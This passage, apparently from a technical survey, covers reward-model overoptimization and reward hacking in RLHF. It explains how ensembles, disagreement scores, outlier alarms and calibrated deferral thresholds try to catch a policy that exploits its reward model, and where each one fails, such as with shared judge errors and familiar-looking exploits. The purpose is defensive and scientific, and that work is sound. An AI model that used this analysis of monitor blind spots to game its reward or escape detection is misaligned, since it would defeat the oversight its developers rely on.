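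Miranda and colleagues found that prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity benefited most from human labels. They studied training data, so the same prompts may not be the best ones to defer once a reward model is in use. But the pattern resembles what Li and colleagues found with GPT-6, whose advantage over JEV was largest on moderately difficult items. A router that ranks cases by difficulty or uncertainty alone would put the most extreme cases first, but a better judge didn't help most on those cases in either study.

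Predicting the benefit of deferral requires collecting both kinds of verdict on thousands of cases, so that the router can be trained on where they differ. The predictions also depend on the reviewer. If the operator replaces the language model or hires different annotators, the old estimates of who does better on which cases may no longer hold. An uncertainty score does not need retraining when the reviewer changes.

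## Testing whether uncertainty rises when a policy exploits the reward model

An uncertainty score that works on a fixed benchmark may miss the errors that a policy learns to exploit, or rise only after the policy has become worse. Testing for this requires following a policy while it optimises against the reward model.

### Overoptimization in a controlled experiment

Measuring overoptimization with people would take thousands of new labels at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the gold reward. The experiment had four steps:

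1. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 comparisons, always preferring the response it scored higher.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons.
3. They optimised a policy against each small model, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning.
4. They scored the resulting responses with both the small model and the gold model.

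The small model's reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. To compare runs, the researchers measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence,

KL = average of log[π(y | x) / π_init(y | x)] over responses y from the current policy π,

where π_init is the starting policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy that wrote only a certain 1% of the starting policy's responses, in their original proportions, would be log 100 = 4.6 nats away. For best-of-n selection, the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 nats for n = 100.

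With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the gold reward R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy has a gold reward of zero. The constant α describes how strongly optimisation helps at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation counteracts that gain. Both are fitted separately for each method. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold reward peaks at 1 when d is 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 responses per prompt. It returns to zero when d is 4, a KL divergence of 16 nats, or about 24 million responses per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

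KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning had a much larger KL divergence for the same change in gold reward. A policy can also change a lot in ways unrelated to reward. An alarm set at a fixed KL using best-of-n data would therefore go off too early for reinforcement learning.

Random noise in the reward doesn't explain why the gold reward falls. If the reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, a response with a reward 2 points above average has an expected gold reward 1 point above average. Selecting for high reward then raises the expected gold reward by less than it raises the reward, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be responses outside the reward model's training distribution. If they are right, uncertainty scores might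 detect the problem, because epistemic uncertainty should be high on such responses.

The gold model came from the same GPT-3 family as the models under test, so the comparison missed any errors they shared. The researchers also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they advised caution in extrapolating to policies that could.

### Why average measurements miss the danger

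Suppose the reward model wrongly scores 1% of a policy's responses above all the others, with low uncertainty. A draw of 100 responses contains at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Best-of-100 selection then returns one of them, because it picks the response with the highest reward.

| Responses drawn | Chance of at least one overrated response, if 1% are overrated | If 0.1% are overrated |
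|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

On a test set of randomly paired responses, only about 2% of comparisons would include an overrated response. Even if the reward model gets all of these wrong, they add ten errors to a test of 500 comparisons. Suppose the total error rate is 25% and the uncertainty score has an AUROC of 0.80 on the other errors. If the score ranks every comparison with an overrated response among the least uncertain, the overall AUROC falls only to 0.74. That would look ordinary, even though the score would miss most of the errors after best-of-100 selection.

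Imperfect detection helps, but more optimisation can undo the benefit. If a filter removes 90% of the overrated responses before selection, their share falls from about 1% to 0.1%. The chance that best-of-100 selection returns one falls from 63% to 10%, but it rises back to 63% with best-of-1,000. A detection rate measured at one level of optimisation is therefore weak evidence of safety at another, even if the rate stays the same.

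The alternative is to select a response first and defer if its score is uncertain. With the same 90% detection rate, about 6% of prompts would get an overrated response that wasn't deferred, but 57% would go to the reviewer even without false alarms. Filtering first needs no reviewer, but it provides no correct verdict on the discarded responses.

### Following an optimisation run

A useful test has to answer two questions: whether the score identifies the overrated responses at each stage, and whether it gives a warning before true quality starts to fall. One procedure is:

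1. Fix the reward model, the uncertainty score and the alarm threshold before the test runs begin, using separate runs to choose the threshold.
2. Optimise a policy against the reward model and save about 20 checkpoints, evenly spaced in d. For best-of-n, save the winners at n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.
3. Have every checkpoint answer the same held-out prompts.
4. Pair each answer with the starting policy's answer to the same prompt, and record the reward model's verdict, the gold verdict and the uncertainty score.
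5. Count an answer as overrated if the reward model prefers it to the starting policy's answer and the gold model doesn't, leaving out gold ties.
6. At each checkpoint, take the answers that the reward model prefers and compute the AUROC for separating the overrated ones from the rest.
7. Record when the share of answers above the uncertainty threshold first sets off the alarm, and compare this with the peak of the gold reward.
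8. Repeat with other random seeds and on healthy runs, where the gold reward is still rising at the end.

Pairing the answers avoids the offset problem and means that each deferral decision still applies to a comparison. Uncertainty and overrating may both rise during training, so computing the AUROC separately for each checkpoint avoids the pooling problem described earlier.

A policy trained directly on the gold reward is a good control because it moves away from its starting point as other policies do, but doesn't exploit the reward model under test. Suppose two scores, A and B, each flag 5% of the starting policy's answers, and the alarm goes off when more than 10% of answers are flagged.

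| Distance d | Gold reward in the exploiting run | A: flagged, exploiting run | A: flagged, healthy run | B: flagged, exploiting run | B: flagged, healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 12% | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 25% | 24% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 40% | 38% | 22% | 6% |
| 4 | 0 | 60% | 55% | 45% | 7% |

Score A raises an alarm well before the gold reward peaks, but it also does so on the healthy run, so it mainly measures how far the policy has moved. Score B responds to exploitation, but its alarm comes after the gold reward has begun to fall. Lowering the alarm level to 8% would make B's alarm come at the peak, though the evaluator would have to test that level on further runs.

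The same test should include simple alarms based on KL divergence and average response length. Both measures often rise during training, so an uncertainty score justifies its extra computation only if it detects exploitation better than these alarms do.

The evaluator should also report an interval for the location of the gold peak. In the example, the gold reward is 1.00 at the peak and 0.94 at both d = 1.5 and d = 2.5. If gold rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across answers, an average over 200 prompts has a standard error of 0.07, so the measured peak could easily be in the wrong place. The evaluator can estimate the interval by resampling whole prompts and locating the peak in each resample.

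Estimating the false-alarm rate requires many separate runs, because checkpoints from one run are closely related. Ten healthy runs without a false alarm are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 26% per run.

Best-of-n is the easier method to start with, because one large set of sampled responses per prompt gives results for every smaller n. Large values of n still take a lot of compute. Coste, Anwar and colleagues needed about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts for *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

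### What ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-reward experiment with open models to test whether ensembles reduce overoptimization. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

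They combined the five rewards in three ways: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting λ times the variance from the mean. Suppose the members give one response rewards of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1, and all give another response a reward of 2. The first response scores higher by the mean (3 to 2), but the second scores higher by the lowest reward (2 to −1) and by the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 (2 to 1).

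In best-of-n selection with reward models of 44 million parameters, all three rules improved the final gold reward over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, while the other two rules showed none up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats.

Overoptimization was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning. Using the lowest reward or penalizing variance reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small KL divergence penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

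These are strong results for ensemble members that differed only in their random seeds. But taking the mean of their scores, which ignores disagreement, also improved the gold reward, so part of the gain came from averaging out individual errors. The range of optimisation was also limited. An exploit that appears once in a million responses would turn up in only about 1% of samples of 12,500 responses.

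In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining helped more than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In both kinds, the members still shared the errors described earlier, and when every member overrates a response, even the lowest of their rewards is too high.

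Hahami and colleagues later showed that the three rules are special cases or approximations of one cautious reward,

r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where the average is over the plausible rewards r for a response, and β now sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest reward. If the plausible rewards follow a normal distribution, the result is the mean minus σ²/(2β), so λ is 1/(2β).

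Hahami and colleagues suggest using the weight of the KL penalty as β by default. With a weight of 0.01, this gives λ = 50, which is 100 times the value of 0.5 that worked best for best-of-n in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings need not match, and suggest that a freely tuned λ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances. A penalty that works after tuning is therefore weak evidence that the variance is accurate.

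### Penalising uncertainty and deferring on it

An uncertainty penalty can prevent overoptimization even when the uncertainty score poorly identifies which responses need review. The penalty only has to lower an overrated response's score below that of some other acceptable response. Penalising many good responses by mistake may do little harm, because the policy can usually write others.

Suppose a score flags 90% of overrated responses and 20% of good ones. Before any optimisation, 10 of every 1,000 responses are overrated. Deferring every flagged response then takes 207 reviews and catches nine overrated responses. At the first section's prices of 10 per error and 1 per review, a perfect reviewer would save 90 in errors but cost 207 in reviews. Using the same score as a penalty could remove most of the overrated responses without any reviews.

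After best-of-100 selection, about 634 of 1,000 winners are overrated. The same score now sends about 644 winners to the reviewer, of which 571 are overrated. Deferral is clearly worthwhile, since it saves 5,710 at a cost of 644, but it misses about 63 overrated winners. Optimisation has made the cases that the score flags much more likely to be errors.

Coste and colleagues penalised disagreement between reward models and measured the gold reward of the resulting policies. This is the right way to evaluate a penalty, but an operator who wants to defer also needs to know what share of overrated responses the uncertainty score flags and what share of the reviews it triggers are unnecessary. A higher final gold reward doesn't establish either.

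### Errors that never appear as disagreement

A 2026 analysis explains how far disagreement can go as a warning. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide the errors of J judges into a part that the judges share and a part on which they differ. Averaging cancels much of the second part but leaves the first. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

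- variance of the average judge's error = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]
- expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Here disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean, after removing constant offsets between judges. The two quantities always add up to σ². With five judges and σ² = 1, they are:

| Correlation between errors | Error left after averaging | Disagreement |
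|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

A policy can exploit only the errors that remain after averaging the judges' scores, and disagreement between the judges measures the errors that cancel out. If the judges' individual errors are the same size, an ensemble is therefore easiest to exploit when its judges disagree least, which is also when it looks most certain.

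No cleverer formula applied to the same scores can fix this. Suppose all five judges score response A at 3 and response B at 1. Perhaps these are the true qualities. Or perhaps A's true quality is 0 and every judge overrates it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as a human label or a unit test, can distinguish them. (Knowledge about how the errors arise could also help, but it would have to come from somewhere other than the scores.)

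Afrin and Shihab also bound how much selection can exploit the shared error. If the error of the average score has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the response chosen from K candidates is overrated on average by at most √(2v log K), apart from any constant offset. For K = 100 and five judges whose errors each have variance 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2.35. Adding infinitely many such judges would lower it only to 2.15, while five judges with independent errors would lower it to 1.36. The bound for a policy that adapts to earlier scores assumes that the errors continue to meet the same conditions as the policy adapts, which is doubtful in reinforcement learning.

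Their test on real models used five judges from three model families to choose among 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. Averaging all five judges led to a correct choice on 2.8 percentage points more problems than using single judges (interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it also reduced overrating. But averaging still led to a correct choice on only 10% of the 120 test problems, although 37% had a correct answer among the 32. A variance penalty reached 10.8%, which isn't distinguishable from the plain average. The answers came from a weak model that solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the size of these effects may not carry over to stronger policies.

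Random noise in the gold reward is also a problem for the test procedure. It looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges, because subtracting the gold score adds the same noise to every judge's measured error. If five judges have independent errors of variance 1 and the gold noise has variance 0.5, their measured errors will have a correlation of 0.33.

Two gold models can remove this effect if each one's noise is independent of the other's and of the judges' errors. The evaluator measures the judges' errors against each gold model and takes the covariance between the two sets of measurements, so the noise averages out. But the two learned models that Afrin and Shihab tried as gold standards barely met these conditions outside mathematics. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the choice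 of gold model would heavily affect which responses count as overrated.

### An alarm based on outliers

An alarm can look for unusual responses instead of disagreement. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) builds such an alarm into a reward model called InfoRM. InfoRM compresses each prompt and response into a short list of numbers, s, and predicts the reward from s alone. Training rewards it for predicting human preferences and penalises it for keeping other information about the text, which is meant to remove features such as length when they don't matter to people.

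The alarm measures how far a new response lies from the starting policy's responses, using the Mahalanobis distance

D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)],

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of s over the starting policy's responses. The covariance makes the distance depend on what is normal for each feature. Suppose s has two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response one unit from the mean in the first feature has a distance of 1, but one unit in the second gives a distance of 10.

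If s is normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution. The system flags a response when the chance of a distance at least as large is below 1% under that distribution, which with two features means a distance above 3.03. The share of flagged responses, called the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), measures how severe the exploitation has become.

Miao and colleagues tested the idea with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled responses as reward hacking if they were too cautious, verbose or repetitive, or if they missed the point. These responses had much larger distances than normal ones. When the policy trained against a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply, while GPT-4's preference for the policy's answers declined late in training.

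Penalising the distance during training also helped. With Llama 2 7B on prompts about harmful requests, the policy trained with the penalty beat the one trained without it in 39% of GPT-4's comparisons, lost in 16% and tied in the rest.

The plots clearly separate hacked from normal responses, but the main text doesn't give an AUROC, a false-alarm rate or a lead time before quality falls. GPT-4's labels also cover only familiar kinds of exploitation. It would probably label a fluent, well-organised answer with a persuasive mistake as normal, so the test wouldn't count a failure to flag that answer as an error.

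More than 1% of new responses from the starting policy may exceed the 1% threshold. The researchers discarded responses far from the centre to make the rest look more like a normal distribution, which made the estimated spread smaller. Measuring MOP on a new, unfiltered sample from the starting policy would give the real false-alarm rate.

Outliers in a standard reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, and Miao and colleagues conclude that MOP is suitable only for InfoRM. An operator therefore can't add MOP to an existing standard reward model without retraining it.

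### Reducing the influence of uncertain rewards

Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling (UARM), the quantile method of Pan and colleagues, addresses a different part of the problem. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, scores several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

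In one example, a user asks for a brief tip. A good, short response gets a reward of 8, while a wordy one full of buzzwords gets 20, which raises the average of the four responses to 9. The good response's advantage is −0.15 and the wordy one's is +1.66, so training discourages the better response.

UARM converts the width of each response's prediction interval into a noise variance. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards to estimate the true variation, S. The new advantage is

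[S / (S + noise variance)] × (reward − group average) / √S.

Suppose the wordy response has a noise variance of 80 and the other three have 1. The wordy response's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.51. But the good response's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.20, because the group average still includes the inflated reward and the method now divides by a smaller number. In this example, UARM would reduce the push towards the exploit but still train the policy away from the good answer.

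The experiments tested how well interval width ranks ordinary predictions. On the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals, the mean squared error was 0.387 on HelpSteer, compared with 0.611 for a random half scored by a model without uncertainty estimates. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 0.383 and 1.481. UARM also beat the other uncertainty methods on all three datasets, although these comparisons don't separate prediction accuracy from ranking quality.

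Pan and colleagues' results come from fixed datasets, so they don't test the abstract's claim that the method reduces reward hacking. The researchers leave broader tests in policy training to future work and name severe distribution shift during training as a possible weakness. It is still unknown whether the intervals widen when a policy starts to exploit the reward model.

### Exploits that look familiar

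Distance-based alarms work best when exploitation makes responses unusual, for example extremely long. But a policy can exploit a reward model's mistaken preference without writing anything unusual. Suppose 10% of the starting policy's answers are lists, the reward model overrates lists, and after training 90% of answers are lists. Each list resembles many earlier ones, so the share of outliers may not rise at all. The energy score that LeVine and colleagues tested would have a similar limitation.

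Comparing whole batches would reveal the change immediately. In 200 answers, we would expect the starting policy to write about 20 lists, give or take four, and the trained policy about 180. But this comparison can't show whether the lists are worse than the answers they replaced, and the same change could appear if people really did prefer lists. It could justify pausing the run for a check, but not deferring one list ahead of another.

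The evaluator can measure this weakness by separating overrated responses whose distance is typical of the starting policy's responses from those further away. Reporting the detection rate for each group prevents bizarre exploits, which are easy to detect, from hiding failures to detect ordinary-looking ones. The test runs should include at least one reward model with a known bias toward a common feature. The evaluator can create this bias by altering some of the training labels.

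During real training, finding exploits that no available score flags as unfamiliar requires checking a random sample of the responses the system didn't defer. If 1% of those responses are overrated, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the policy has already learned the exploit and 10% are overrated, 29 checks give the same chance.

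## Setting a deferral threshold and checking its error rate after a shift

An operator who wants at most 5% of the reward model's undeferred verdicts to be wrong needs that limit to hold on new comparisons as well as on the test set. Chow's rule gives a threshold directly, but only if the reward model's probabilities are accurate. The alternative is to choose the threshold by counting errors on labelled comparisons, called calibration data, and allowing for sampling error.

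### From a count of errors to a limit

For a threshold fixed in advance, the procedure is:

1. Apply the threshold to the calibration data and count the accepted comparisons, n, and the errors among them, k.
2. Find the highest true error rate R at which k or fewer errors among n comparisons would still have at least a 5% chance.
3. Use the threshold if R is no higher than the target. Otherwise, defer more or collect more labels.

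The second step gives the Clopper–Pearson upper bound,

U = the largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ,

where δ is the accepted chance of being misled, here 5%. The 95% confidence describes the procedure. If many operators each drew their own calibration data and tested the same unsafe threshold, at most 5% of them would approve it.

If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in 59 accepted comparisons would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So when there are no errors, an upper limit of 5% on the error rate, with 95% confidence, requires at least 59 accepted comparisons. A limit of 1% requires 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is also just under 5%.

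A perfect record is a lot to ask. A threshold with a true error rate of 2% would get through 59 comparisons without an error only 30% of the time. Larger samples leave room for some errors:

| Errors found | Accepted comparisons needed for a 5% limit | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 153 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 208 | 2.4% |
| 9 | 311 | 2.9% |

With 400 accepted comparisons, the rule allows 12 errors. A threshold with a true error rate of 2% now passes about 94% of the time. The earlier threshold with a true error rate of 6% had a 23% chance of a measured error rate of 5% or less, but it passes this rule less than 1% of the time.

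### Trying several thresholds

Operators usually want the threshold that defers the fewest cases, so they test several. Each unsafe threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing. With ten unsafe thresholds and independent tests, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 40%. In practice, the tests aren't independent because the thresholds accept mostly the same comparisons. This makes the chance lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

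The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, each has to pass at 99.5% confidence, which raises the number of error-free comparisons needed for a 5% error limit from 59 to 104.

Fixed-sequence testing usually wastes less data. The operator lists the thresholds in advance, from the strictest to the most permissive, tests each at the full 95% confidence, and stops at the first failure. The last threshold that passed is the one to use. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration comparisons:

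| Accepted | Errors found | Errors allowed for a 5% limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 4 | Pass |
| 300 | 5 | 8 | Pass |
| 400 | 10 | 12 | Pass |
| 500 | 18 | 16 | Fail, so stop |
| 700 | – | 25 | Not tested |

The operator uses the third threshold, which has 40% coverage. The fourth has a measured error rate of 3.6%, but 500 comparisons aren't enough to rule out a true rate above 5%.

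This needs no further correction because an unsafe threshold can be chosen only if the first unsafe one on the list passes, and that one is tested only once. However, the list has to start with a threshold that accepts enough comparisons to be able to pass. A threshold that accepts 40 calibration comparisons can't pass even with no errors, and its failure would end the search. In one of the six main runs of SHIFT-JEV, the system that Saeed and colleagues built for decision models, the strictest candidate failed and ended the search, although later ones would have passed.

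The method also loses coverage if stricter thresholds aren't reliably more accurate. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this becomes a problem when a judge picks the best of many responses. They compared pairs of thresholds and counted how often the stricter one agreed less with people. For a 72-billion-parameter judge of summaries, the share rose from 14% with five candidates to 34% with 20, where 50% would mean that confidence was unrelated to accuracy. They describe this relation as an assumption behind the guarantee. The argument about the first unsafe threshold works without it, but the search may stop much too early. They address the problem by selecting a shortlist first and then choosing within it. Anyone who uses a reward model for best-of-n selection should therefore calibrate on that task instead of relying on a threshold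 set for pairs of responses.

### Three systems with guarantees

Three recent systems apply these ideas to language-model judges. All three assume that calibration cases and later cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution is the same in any order. Cases drawn independently from one unchanging source meet this condition.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) use three judges, ordered from cheapest to most expensive: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A comparison moves to the next judge when the current one isn't confident enough, and the system abstains if GPT-4 isn't confident either. To measure confidence, they prompt each judge several times with example choices from different annotators and average the resulting probabilities. They set each judge's threshold by fixed-sequence testing, dividing δ by three because any of the three thresholds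 could fail.

They guarantee that, for at least 90% of calibration sets, accepted verdicts will agree with the human label at the target rate or better. They tested this on 1,000 splits of the data. With 500 calibration comparisons of summaries and a 90% agreement target, the system met the target in 90.8% of splits and accepted 55.7% of comparisons. When they instead used the most permissive GPT-4 threshold whose measured agreement met the target, the system met it in only 47.5% of splits and accepted 57.7% of comparisons. Allowing for sampling error therefore reduced coverage only slightly here, although the two systems also used different judges.

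Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, control the error rate on average over calibration samples, which is a weaker aim. Their judge sees each comparison in both orders, and the uncertainty score is the entropy of the average preference probability. With a target α, the rule accepts a threshold if

errors ≤ α × accepted − 1,

and picks the most permissive threshold that qualifies. For a 5% target, 20 accepted comparisons without an error are enough, compared with 59 under the binomial bound. With 400 accepted, the rule allows 19 errors instead of 12.

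In 1,000 splits of each of three benchmarks, the average error rate for a 10% target was between 9.7% and 9.9%. But the general guarantee appears too strong. If a judge is wrong on 20% of comparisons and its uncertainty score is useless, there is an 11% chance that the ten comparisons with the lowest scores contain no error, which is enough to satisfy the rule for a 10% target. Yet 20% of the accepted verdicts will be wrong at any threshold the rule then picks. The proof treats the calibration comparisons and the new one as interchangeable after the threshold is set, although the threshold depends only on the calibration comparisons. An operator who uses this rule should still test the chosen threshold on fresh data.

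In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the same three researchers study judges that decide whether a factual answer is correct. An uncertain judge gets three web search results and tries again, and the system abstains if the judge is still uncertain. The retry works like deferral to a better-informed reviewer. With a 20% error target, web search raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's coverage from 7% to 82% on answers to questions from Google searches.

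Badshah and colleagues' 95% guarantee applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, one for each attempt. Their main experiments instead search many pairs and choose the one with the highest coverage, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. With 1,000 calibration cases, there could be a million pairs, and a full Bonferroni correction would then require 328 error-free cases to support a 5% error limit. They also report a corrected version. In the main experiments, average error rates stayed within the target, but this doesn't show that the error rate was within the target in 95% of splits.

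The three systems had the following coverage with a 10% error target. Ranges show the spread across judges and, for factual answers, across the two models that wrote them.

| System | Test data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| *Trust or Escalate* | Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 56% |
| | Chatbot Arena conversations | 48% |
| *SCOPE* | MT-Bench | 25–54% |
| | RewardBench | 59–98% |
| | Chatbot Arena conversations | 43–58% |
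| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* | TriviaQA | 32–78% |
| | Natural Questions | 2–20% |
| | PopQA | 0–89% |
| | HotpotQA | 2–30% |

A system can therefore stay within the error limit and still be barely usable. On RewardBench, reaching 98% coverage took little skill at choosing which cases to defer, because that judge was wrong on only about 11% of all comparisons.

### What would change for a trained reward model

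All three studies test language-model judges rather than reward models trained on comparisons. The binomial calculation also works for a reward model, because it needs only a verdict, an uncertainty score and a label for each case. The score could be the margin or the spread across an ensemble. Coverage would depend on how well that score ranks the reward model's errors, so the figures above don't apply to reward models.

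The calibration comparisons must be separate from the reward model's training data, where its error rate is misleadingly low. If developers retrain the reward model on new labels, the old threshold's guarantee no longer holds, even if overall accuracy improves.

Labelling errors also limit the error rates an operator can certify. In the earlier example, noisy labels made a true error rate of 5% look like 23%, and no valid procedure could confirm a 5% limit from such labels. Jung and colleagues used the majority label from several annotators where they could. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, with a 15% target on Natural Questions, one judge's coverage was 56% when another language model decided whether answers matched the reference. Coverage was zero under exact matching, which counted many correct answers as wrong.

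People may disagree about the deferred cases as well. Jung and colleagues collected three to five extra labels for each of 600 conversations. On average, 90% of annotators chose the majority answer on accepted comparisons and 82% on deferred ones. A human reviewer would therefore be somewhat less reliable than usual on the deferred cases, and a guarantee about the accepted cases doesn't account for this.

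The largest difference is that a policy may train on the reward model's scores, whereas the judges in these studies assessed finished responses from models that weren't learning from their verdicts.

### How a changing policy breaks exchangeability

Suppose an operator calibrates a threshold before training starts and leaves it in place.

1. The starting policy writes responses for 1,000 calibration comparisons. The reward model accepts 800 and gets 24 wrong, which supports an upper limit of about 4.2%.
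2. In eight of the 24 errors, the reward model confidently preferred an answer that cites an invented source. The other 16 errors have nothing in common.
3. The reward model gives answers with invented sources high rewards, so training makes them more common.
4. After training, they decide 20% of the accepted comparisons instead of 1%. The reward model is still wrong on 2% of the rest.
5. The error rate among accepted comparisons is now 20% + 0.8 × 2%, or about 22%.

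The guarantee fails because the mixture of cases has changed since the calibration data was collected. The reward model and the threshold are the same, the model is no worse at any given kind of comparison, and the calculation in step 1 was correct for the policy at that time. The new mixture depends on the reward model's own mistakes, which makes optimisation against a reward model a more adversarial shift than an unrelated change in what users ask.

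*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* treats any change of task, judge or answering model as a reason to recalibrate. In reinforcement learning, the answering model changes at every step. In the paper's PopQA results with a 10% target, the same 8-billion-parameter judge could accept 87% of its verdicts on one model's answers but only 6% on another's.

### What happened under shift

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) showed early on that confidence works poorly on new domains. The researchers trained a question-answering model on one dataset, SQuAD, and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and other datasets. The model was overconfident on unfamiliar questions. Using its own probabilities to choose which questions to answer, it could answer 48% of them while keeping 80% accuracy. Using a second model that predicted its errors raised this to 56%. The second model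 was trained on some unfamiliar questions, and it helped even when those questions came from a different domain than the test questions.

Jung and colleagues tested a milder shift by calibrating on Chatbot Arena responses from one set of models and testing on responses from others. The system still met its 90% agreement target in 90.7% of splits, but coverage under the shift was 31.8%, down from 48.1% without it. This result is encouraging for responses from new models, but it is weak evidence about an optimised policy because the platform was the same and no model had trained against the judges.

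Saeed and colleagues tested harsher changes. They fine-tuned two small language models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on multiple-choice tasks such as classifying news and answering science questions. They then measured errors in nine shifted settings, including bank customers' requests, unfamiliar topics and altered option lists. They trained each model three times, giving 27 tests per model. They set thresholds with a 10% error target and 90% confidence on the calibration data.

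| Uncertainty score and threshold | Tests above 10% error, smaller model | Coverage | Tests above 10% error, larger model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
| Learned score | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV, with separate thresholds | 4 of 27 | 33% | 6 of 27 | 60% |

The first two rows use the same calibration procedure on the same data, so the difference comes from the scores. The learned score also uses the margin between the top two options and the number of options. Saeed and colleagues think the highest probability means different things in lists of different lengths. Comparisons always have two options, so a reward model's margin might not have this weakness.

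These counts are rough, because the 27 tests share test items and a small test can exceed 10% by chance. Five of the full system's six failures on the larger model came from a single training run, so one unlucky calibration can affect many settings. Saeed and colleagues claim a guarantee only for the kinds of data they calibrated on, and say no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

### Possible repairs

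Reweighting reuses the old calibration data but gives more weight to cases that have become more common. In the example with invented sources, the eight affected comparisons would each get a weight of 20 and the other 792 a weight of about 0.81. The weighted error rate is then 22%, which is correct.

The method assumes that each kind of comparison keeps the same error rate after the shift, that the operator can estimate the weights, and that every kind appears in the calibration data. Weighting cannot correct for a kind that is missing. If invented sources had appeared in only 0.1% of comparisons, a sample of 1,000 would have had a 37% chance of containing none. A few large weights also make the estimate noisy. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the 800 accepted comparisons carry as much information as 172 equally weighted ones.

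For a language model, the operator can compute a response's weight from its probabilities under the old and new policies. But reweighting reduces the effective sample size to an average of at most about n × e^(−KL), where n is the number of calibration comparisons and KL is the divergence of the new policy from the old one. Best-of-100 selection is 3.6 nats from the starting policy, so even if it affects only one response in each pair, 1,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of at most about 27. Reweighting may work when users' topics change, but it is unlikely to work under strong optimisation.

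Another approach is to set a separate threshold for each group, such as mathematics, code and safety. This prevents a low error rate on common cases from hiding a high one on rare cases, and it keeps the guarantee when only the sizes of the groups change. However, each group needs its own labels. To show with 95% confidence that all ten of ten groups meet a 5% error limit, each group needs at least 104 accepted comparisons without an error, or 1,040 in total. If a policy discovers an exploit within mathematics, the mathematics threshold fails just as a single threshold for all groups would.

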